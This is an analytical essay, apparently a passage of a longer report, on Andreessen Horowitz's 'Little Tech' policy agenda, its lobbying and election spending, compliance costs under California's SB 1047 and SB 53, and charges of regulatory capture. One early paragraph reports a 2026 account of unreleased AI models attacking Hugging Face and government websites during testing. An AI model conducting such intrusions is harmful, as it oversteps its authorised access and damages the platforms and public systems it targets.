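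Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, raised a harder objection, that some harms may be irreversible and some may happen before a company releases anything. He compared frontier AI development to research that makes viruses more dangerous, where a leak could kill millions and a later fine wouldn't help. Perault replied that society gives researchers broad latitude because the same work can produce cures, and that it punishes release or misuse instead. He conceded that he didn't know the law on biological research, which supports his argument less than he assumed. American laboratories must register with the federal government before working with pathogens such as Ebola, and must follow security rules during the work.

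Perault had a better argument about what the proposed AI laws would achieve. Many of them would require companies to write and publish safety plans, and he doubted that this would prevent many accidents. Labenz agreed that published plans were a weak barrier, but he mainly wanted to avoid "flying blind" while companies used powerful models internally. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how capable AI will become, and how soon. If the worst likely outcome is fraud or discrimination, courts can deal with it afterwards.

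Events in 2026 supported Labenz's side. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) described experiments that summer in which AI companies' unreleased models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and government websites in Australia and the United States. Breaking into computers is already illegal, as a16z could answer, but prosecutors could act only after the break-ins, and the harm happened during development and testing, which would go unregulated under the slogan. In 2025, Perault had left some room for going beyond existing law, which he called a good place to start and "probably not where we end".

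The roadmap's split between federal and state authority creates another gap. It reserves the regulation of model development for Congress and would let states police only harmful use, so if Congress passes nothing, nobody regulates development. This was a real possibility by December 11, 2025, when President Trump signed an order to discourage state AI laws, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). Congress had not yet passed a national standard to replace them.

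### Who argued the case

Martin Casado, a general partner, led the firm's most prominent fight over AI, which was against California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

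Casado considered the bill the worst of the hundreds of AI bills then before American legislatures, because it made developers liable. *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (Brice, 2024) reports that he called this a departure from 30 to 40 years of software policy, though he allowed that it was "maybe" worth doing for AI. He also said that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias and should be one voice in the debate, but "in that case I was actually driving the conversation".

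Like a16z, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the main AI bill of 2024, even though the agenda's theory predicts that dominant companies welcome heavy rules. They may have opposed it only because it imposed costs on them and spared smaller companies. If so, the bill was a poor example of regulatory capture.

Kupor did not sign the agenda, the statement with Microsoft or the March 2025 recommendations, and none of the firm's main AI texts quotes him. There are few public statements by him about AI regulation or the agenda from these two years. When the podcast's host asked McCune how the agenda came about, McCune gave "a ton of credit to Marc and Ben". Perault said the principle of regulating use was in place before he arrived, but did not name who devised it.

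Kupor's Senate confirmation hearing was on April 3, 2025, three weeks after a16z published its recommendations. In his opening statement, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Nomination of Scott Kupor and Eric M. Ueland* (2025), he discussed the national debt and a federal appraisal system that rated 69 percent of employees above average and 0.4 percent below. He told senators he had helped a16z grow from three people to more than 600. He did not mention AI regulation or Little Tech, but a nominee for a personnel job had little reason to.

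The evidence that Kupor wrote the agenda is thin. It overlaps with his 2016 testimony on taxes, immigration, procurement and incumbents, but these were standard topics for the venture industry, and it leaves out IPOs, one of his regular subjects. As a senior colleague of the founders, he may well have discussed the agenda with them.

### What a compliance cost does to a startup

The agenda's main economic claim is that the same rule costs a small company far more, relative to its size, than a large one. For example, an AI law that costs every company it covers $1 million a year would take 20 percent of a hypothetical startup's $5 million revenue and 0.002 percent of a hypothetical incumbent's $50 billion revenue, making the startup's burden 10,000 times heavier relative to revenue.

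The calculation assumes that the law covers both companies. SB 1047 applied only to models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, has the same computing threshold, but its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The table adds a third invented company, a startup with little revenue that has raised enough money to train a frontier model. It assumes both the startup and the incumbent exceed the computing threshold.

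| Company | Annual revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | With SB 1047's threshold | With SB 53's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup making an AI app | $5 million | 20% | Nothing | Nothing |
| Startup training a $150 million model | $50 million | 2% | 2% | Lighter duties only |
| Incumbent | $50 billion | 0.002% | 0.002% | 0.002% |

A threshold removes the problem for ordinary startups and even gives them a small advantage over incumbents. Frontier startups are a harder case, but comparing their compliance costs with their revenue overstates the burden. A company that can spend $150 million on training a model can afford $1 million for compliance, which is less than 1 percent of the training budget.

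a16z has a reply about startups that grow. Perault told The Cognitive Revolution that thresholds based on training cost would soon catch small companies, and that a technical colleague had told him every model costs $100 million to build. This can't be true of the small and specialized models that many startups train, but it may be close for a startup that wants to compete at the frontier. He also noticed that New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill, seemed to add up a company's training costs over time, so that four $25 million models would make it a "large developer". That is a good criticism of the drafting. Perault's own preference was for a revenue threshold, since a company with hundreds of millions of dollars coming in can afford to comply. SB 53 put one on its heaviest duties a few months later. At $500 million in revenue, the $1 million in the illustration comes to 0.2 percent.

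His deeper objection was to the idea of a law for five or ten companies. He feared that lawmakers who design rules for a concentrated market will help create one. But a rule that applies only to the largest companies raises their costs and not their smaller competitors', so it seems unlikely to concentrate the market unless crossing the threshold were very expensive. The firm also accepts the basic idea of a threshold in its own roadmap, which would exempt "less powerful models" from disclosure.

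Startups that build on somebody else's model have a stronger complaint. Under SB 1047, a company that modified a covered model took over the developer's duties only if it spent more than $10 million on the modification. Below that, the original developer stayed responsible for the modified version. A company that gives its model away would then carry legal risk for changes it can't control, and might stop giving it away. If it did, startups would lose a free input even though the law never applied to them. This is a serious argument against SB 1047's liability provisions, but a much weaker one against SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure and reporting.

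The industry objected to SB 53 anyway. American Innovators Network's *How California just got AI regulation all wrong* warned that 50 different state regimes would burden Little Tech disproportionately. Perault had made the same argument in Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025), and a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* added that small developers can't easily keep a product out of one state or pass the cost to customers. The number of states matters only if their laws apply to startups. Ten laws like the one in the illustration would cost the $5 million startup twice its revenue if they had no thresholds, but nothing if they all had the same thresholds as SB 53.

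The patchwork argument therefore works best against laws like Colorado's, which reaches far beyond frontier developers. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, said the law would "create a complex compliance regime" (quoted in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, argued that the state laws that reach smaller AI companies mostly require notices and transparency, and that he had seen no systematic evidence of them slowing innovation. These laws are new, so the lack of evidence doesn't settle much.

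Research on older regulation partly supports the firm's case. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by about 15 percent just after Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and the vendor market became more concentrated. The GDPR has no general exemption for small companies, so it is a better guide to a law like Colorado's than to SB 53. Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic estimated the share of labor costs that U.S. companies spend on complying with regulation. It was highest at companies with around 500 employees and lower at smaller and larger ones. This fits Perault's worry about growing startups better than McCune's picture of five people in a garage.

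### Karpf's objections

Six days after the agenda appeared, Dave Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, dismissed it as "just a VC wish list" in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (2024). He argued that a16z wants whatever raises the value of its portfolio. In his view, the firm wants light regulation of crypto and AI because it holds companies in both, and it is happy to have government as a customer.

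The firm answers that its interests and the public's coincide over time. Its funds last ten years or more, and Perault said that scams and unsafe products would ruin the market in which it hopes to sell its stakes. This incentive is real, but it covers only harms that also hurt investors. A company can be very profitable while it harms people who are not its customers, and a fund can sell its shares before that harm becomes obvious. Karpf's objection is also limited, because the firm's motive is a reason to check its claims about compliance costs, but those claims could still be true.

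Karpf also accused the firm of opposing consumer protection. He cited a Federal Trade Commission memo that warned companies not to misrepresent their AI products, and wrote that the agenda is fighting this kind of policing. The founders had not mentioned the commission or the memo. The firm's later proposals are a more direct response to his charge, because they would apply consumer-protection law to AI and give enforcement agencies more money and staff. McCune's comments on a16z's podcast made the firm's support for enforcement harder to take at face value. He said consumer protection was very important, but also that the Biden administration had appointed people with that background "to come after private enterprise". Companies sued in the kind of cases Perault wants will often see the agency's motives the same way.

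Karpf's most effective example was the founders' complaint about blocked acquisitions. They object to concentrated markets but also object when regulators stop the biggest technology companies from buying startups. Karpf explained this by saying that a sale to Google or Facebook is how a venture firm gets paid. The agenda's only defense is a remark that the government favors these companies in many other ways. The founders could have argued that blocking sales leads to fewer startups, because investors put more money into startups when they expect to be able to sell them. That may be true, but each sale also removes a possible competitor and makes the incumbent larger, and the agenda doesn't compare the two effects.

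## The policy operation after Kupor and the charge of capture in reverse, 2025 to 2026

Andreessen and Horowitz helped Kupor get his job in government. During the 2024 campaign, in which both founders publicly supported Donald Trump, Kupor told them over Slack that he would consider working for a Trump administration. In September they gave his name to Howard Lutnick, who co-led Trump's transition team, and Lutnick offered him several jobs. On December 22 Trump chose him to run the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), an agency Kupor had not heard of until then. OPM was an odd post for him if the founders wanted someone in office to carry out the Little Tech Agenda.

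By his Senate hearing in April 2025, Kupor had resigned as managing member of 32 a16z funds, according to Mathews (2025), in *Trump appointee Scott Kupor resigns from some a16z funds, boards*. He promised to resign as managing partner, leave the boards of several portfolio companies, including the AI drug-development startup Formation Bio, and sell his holdings in Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and other companies. He would remain a passive investor in 38 other a16z funds but forfeit any carried interest that had not vested when he took office. Because he would keep a stake in startups while selling his shares in incumbents, he still stood to gain from policies that made a16z's companies more valuable.

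The Senate confirmed Kupor on July 9, 2025, and he took office five days later. OPM sets rules for how federal agencies hire and manage civilian staff. It has no power over AI developers or crypto exchanges, but it can affect technology policy indirectly because, as Perault had conceded, agencies need people who understand the technology they oversee. Kupor's record at OPM is mixed on this point. In August 2025 he expected the government to end the year with 300,000 fewer workers, and in December he announced Tech Force, which recruits early-career technologists for two-year stints.

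Tech Force started slowly. By May 2026 it had hired about 200 people, but only 10 were at work. On November 17, Kupor, who was still OPM's director, said about 500 were at work, half the goal for the first group (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026). In August, OPM had also told other agencies to put technology recruiting at the center of their staffing plans (Newhouse, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*, 2026). None of this gives Kupor a say in what an AI or crypto law should require.

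### Lobbying after his departure

The firm's lobbying spending grew in 2025, the year Kupor left. TechCrunch's *a16z Lobbies Washington*, an August 2025 review of official filings, gives totals for 2023 and 2024. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks ties between business and government, puts spending from 2023 through 2025 at $6.24 million. Subtracting TechCrunch's totals leaves about $3.5 million for 2025.

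| Period | a16z's federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $950,000 |
| 2024 | $1.8 million |
| 2025 | about $3.5 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | $660,000 |

The Revolving Door Project separately lists about $1.8 million in payments to outside lobbying firms over the three years. Adding them to the table would probably count the same money twice, because a company with in-house lobbyists normally includes payments to outside firms in the total it reports. Spending in the first quarter of 2026 was below the quarterly average for 2025, so it may have leveled off.

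Few venture firms spend as much on lobbying as a16z. By August 2025 it had reported $1.49 million for the year, compared with $500,000 for General Catalyst and $120,000 for Sequoia Capital. It had also passed the NVCA, the trade group Kupor once chaired, which had reported $1.40 million. But a16z still spent far less than the largest technology companies, such as Meta, which reported about $24 million in 2024.

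The firm's access to officials matters more than these totals. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that when top White House officials and senior Republican congressional aides considered moves affecting AI companies, a16z was regularly the first outsider they called. Their contact was McCune, the lobbyist a16z had hired in 2022. The Revolving Door Project cites a stronger claim from Bloomberg, that McCune has veto power over any AI proposal. That claim comes from one former White House official, and it is unclear whether the official meant that the White House always deferred to McCune or only that it usually asked him.

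### Money for elections

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise unlimited amounts, including from companies, and spend them on elections, as long as it doesn't give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. a16z and its founders have put far more into super PACs than into lobbying.

Fairshake is the crypto industry's main super PAC. According to the Revolving Door Project, a16z gave $47 million to Fairshake and its two affiliates for the 2024 elections, and another $47.5 million for the 2026 elections by July 1, 2026. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) says Fairshake builds a huge fund, uses it to punish candidates who favor unwelcome regulation, and spends on allies in both parties. Fear of an attack ad can sway a sitting member of Congress even if no ad runs.

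Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with around $100 million, copied the method for AI. It supports light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The Revolving Door Project lists $50 million from the firm and $25 million from Andreessen. It probably attributed the founders' personal gifts to the firm, since Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows four contributions from individuals at a16z, totaling $50 million.

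Both groups did badly in competitive races in the November 2026 midterms. Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing candidates. The worst loss was in Ohio, where crypto groups spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. Fairshake had claimed credit for defeating him in 2024. Bryan Steil, chairman of the House subcommittee on digital assets, also lost in 2026, as White (2026) noted the morning after the election in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

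Leading the Future had its main success in a June primary in New York. It spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and he lost, although a rival network backed by the AI company Anthropic spent about $15 million to help him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not produce a nominee opposed to regulation. In the general election the group spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The close race on which it spent the most was the Senate election in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham, who lost.

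### What a16z asked for and what it got

Congress gave the industry more on crypto than on any other issue. In July 2025 it passed the GENIUS Act, which sets rules for stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. The House passed the CLARITY Act the same month, but the Senate had not passed its own version by the end of the year. The House bill would give the CFTC the main role in overseeing tokens tied to working blockchains and limit sales by insiders until a network matures. Kupor had proposed something close to this in 2018. By 2025 much of the industry wanted the same division of oversight, and a16z's crypto specialists had worked on it for years, so the resemblance doesn't show that the idea came from him.

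a16z certainly lobbied on stablecoins and digital assets, and Fairshake gave lawmakers a reason to avoid a fight with the industry. But other crypto companies paid for Fairshake too, and Trump had campaigned as a friend of crypto. To credit a16z with either bill, one would need to know which provisions or votes would have been different without it.

a16z wanted Congress to override many state AI laws, but Congress did not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In place of a law, Trump issued an order on December 11, 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge "cumbersome" state AI rules. An order can't repeal a state law, so its effect depends on what courts accept and on whether states back down. Leading the Future was still seeking a national rulebook in November 2026.

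Here there is some direct evidence of influence. Andreessen had called the state patchwork "a startup killer" the month before, and the Revolving Door Project cites Bloomberg's reporting that a16z helped influence what the administration put in the order. On other AI measures the evidence is mostly about timing:

| Measure | a16z's part | Outcome | Evidence that a16z caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
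| Order on state AI laws | Urged action against state rules | Trump signed it | Bloomberg reported that a16z influenced the contents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Lobbied on the bill | Governor signed a much narrower version | Changes followed lobbying by a16z, OpenAI and others |
| California's AB 1064, on AI and children | Opposed it | Governor vetoed it | Timing only |
| California's SB 53 | Opposed it | Governor signed it | a16z failed to stop it |
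| Federal proposal to drop AI disclosures in health software | Lobbied the health department | Department proposed it in December 2025 | Timing only |

The founders' influence on Trump's policies is harder to establish because they supported a candidate who already agreed with them on much of the agenda. In early January 2025, Clark wrote in *The 'Little Tech Agenda' Becomes a Manifesto for Trump 2.0* that the agenda was a better guide to how Trump would govern than anything from his campaign. Andreessen was then spending about half his time on the transition. He may have changed Trump's plans, or he may mainly have helped refine and find staff for plans that Trump would have followed anyway.

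### Testing the charge of capture in reverse

a16z's critics turn the agenda's accusation around and say that the firm itself bends government, by weakening or blocking rules that would protect the public. Political scientist Daniel Carpenter and historian David Moss call this "corrosive capture". Moss and Carpenter think industry pressure to reduce regulation is now probably much more common than pressure to expand it. If they are right, the agenda warns about the rarer problem.

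Carpenter and Moss (2014) are just as critical of people who see capture everywhere. Their introduction to *Preventing Regulatory Capture* compares weak capture claims to a murder case in which neighbors heard the victim arguing with his son a few days before the killing. The argument makes the son a suspect, but it isn't enough to convict him. To prove capture, a critic has to show that the industry intended to change policy and acted on that intent, that the change harmed a public interest the critic can specify, and that the industry's influence helped cause the change.

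a16z's intent to move policy is easy to prove, since Andreessen and Horowitz announced it. What they wanted from it is in dispute. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), argued that the founders cared about access and power more than policy. He went back to their July 2024 podcast, in which they complained that President Biden would not meet them and that Gary Gensler, the SEC chairman, had turned down at least half a dozen requests. They then spoke warmly of a three-hour dinner with Trump. Masnick also pointed out that Andreessen has sat for years on the board of Meta, one of the incumbents that Little Tech supposedly has to fight.

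The podcast does suggest that the founders felt slighted, but it is normal to want a meeting with the official who regulates your business, and the founders also had real disagreements with Gensler. Masnick's article also creates a problem for the capture charge. By June 2026 he was accusing Trump of "shutting down AI", which a White House that gave a16z's lobbyist a veto would be unlikely to do.

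Johnston (2026), *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, published by Model Republic, is the best source for evidence of public harm. It covers 18 investments that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, considers among the firm's most notorious. One is Doublespeed, which received $1 million from an a16z program and uses racks of real phones to run fake social media accounts whose AI-generated people advertise products. Speaking of earlier work marketing supplements to old people, its founder said such ads should be "kind of illegal". Other investments include AI companion apps linked to suicide and a site hosting thousands of deepfake models, nearly all targeting identifiable women.

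These cases give the public an obvious interest in regulating a16z's companies, but they do not show how much harm the firm's lobbying did. Johnston chose the worst cases from a large portfolio, and some of the conduct already breaks laws that a16z says it wants agencies to enforce. To connect the lobbying to a particular harm, a critic would have to identify a rule that a16z helped to stop and that would have prevented that harm. The most promising candidate is AB 1064, a child-safety bill that a16z lobbied against while investing in companion apps. A critic would still have to show that the bill would have worked and that Governor Newsom would have signed it if a16z had stayed out.

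The Revolving Door Project's dossier is strongest on relationships. It lists former a16z staff in government, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI until June 2026, and Kupor. Of the two jobs, only Krishnan's is relevant to the charge. The dossier says OPM worked with Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency to shrink the workforce, but that has little to do with AI rules, and Kupor took office only after Musk had left.

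The order on state laws comes closest to meeting the test. a16z wanted action against state rules and reportedly helped shape the order. The evidence of harm is weak, because states kept legislating. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month, and Illinois later passed a similar bill. A Leading the Future affiliate supported the Illinois bill, while the a16z-backed American Innovators Network criticized it. The charge is plausible for the order, but nobody has yet shown which protections the public lost because of the order.

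The firm replies that startups had no voice before. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges*, Perault said some companies in the portfolio may not have a general counsel, let alone a policy team. He told Lawfare that the firm wants rules that let small companies compete, not special favors for them. The firm is surely right that most startups had no voice, and the gap between a16z's lobbying budget and Meta's supports the claim.

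But an investor doesn't quite speak for startups. Leading the Future's other large donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, a company Perault had grouped with the giants. The reply also doesn't answer the charge, because a group that once had no influence can still use its new influence to weaken rules that protect other people.

### Sacks against Amodei

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal laws for frontier AI. They would include mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". The Little Tech agenda had made the same charge against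 incumbents. Sacks, Trump's former AI and crypto czar, now co-chairs the president's science council, on which Andreessen also sits. He argued that big labs could absorb the fixed costs, but that the many small custom models businesses are adopting could not.

Sacks doesn't speak for a16z, but he is making the Little Tech agenda's argument. The facts support it better than they did during the fight over SB 1047, because this time the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits on the same day as Amodei. Brockman co-signed OpenAI's appeal, even though he had funded Leading the Future's campaign for light regulation.

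As with the California bills, the effect on startups depends on the threshold. A waiting period before using a frontier model to build its successor would not affect a company that adapts a small model for insurance claims. If audits applied to that company too, Sacks would have a good case. He had made the point more precisely in October about a bill he said Anthropic had written, which would cover models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. More startups will cross it as computing gets cheaper, but a revenue test like California's would fix this.

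In September he said that product liability, not an approval regime, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). His own alternative is less friendly to startups than it sounds, because one large judgment could put a small company out of business. Casado had attacked SB 1047 because it made developers liable.

Carpenter and Moss's test applies to Anthropic as well. Anthropic openly wants these laws and has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the super PAC network that backed Bores, on condition that the money not go to elections. But Congress had passed no such law by December 2, so Sacks's charge of capture was a prediction. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by six weeks, a small sacrifice that its competitors didn't have to make.
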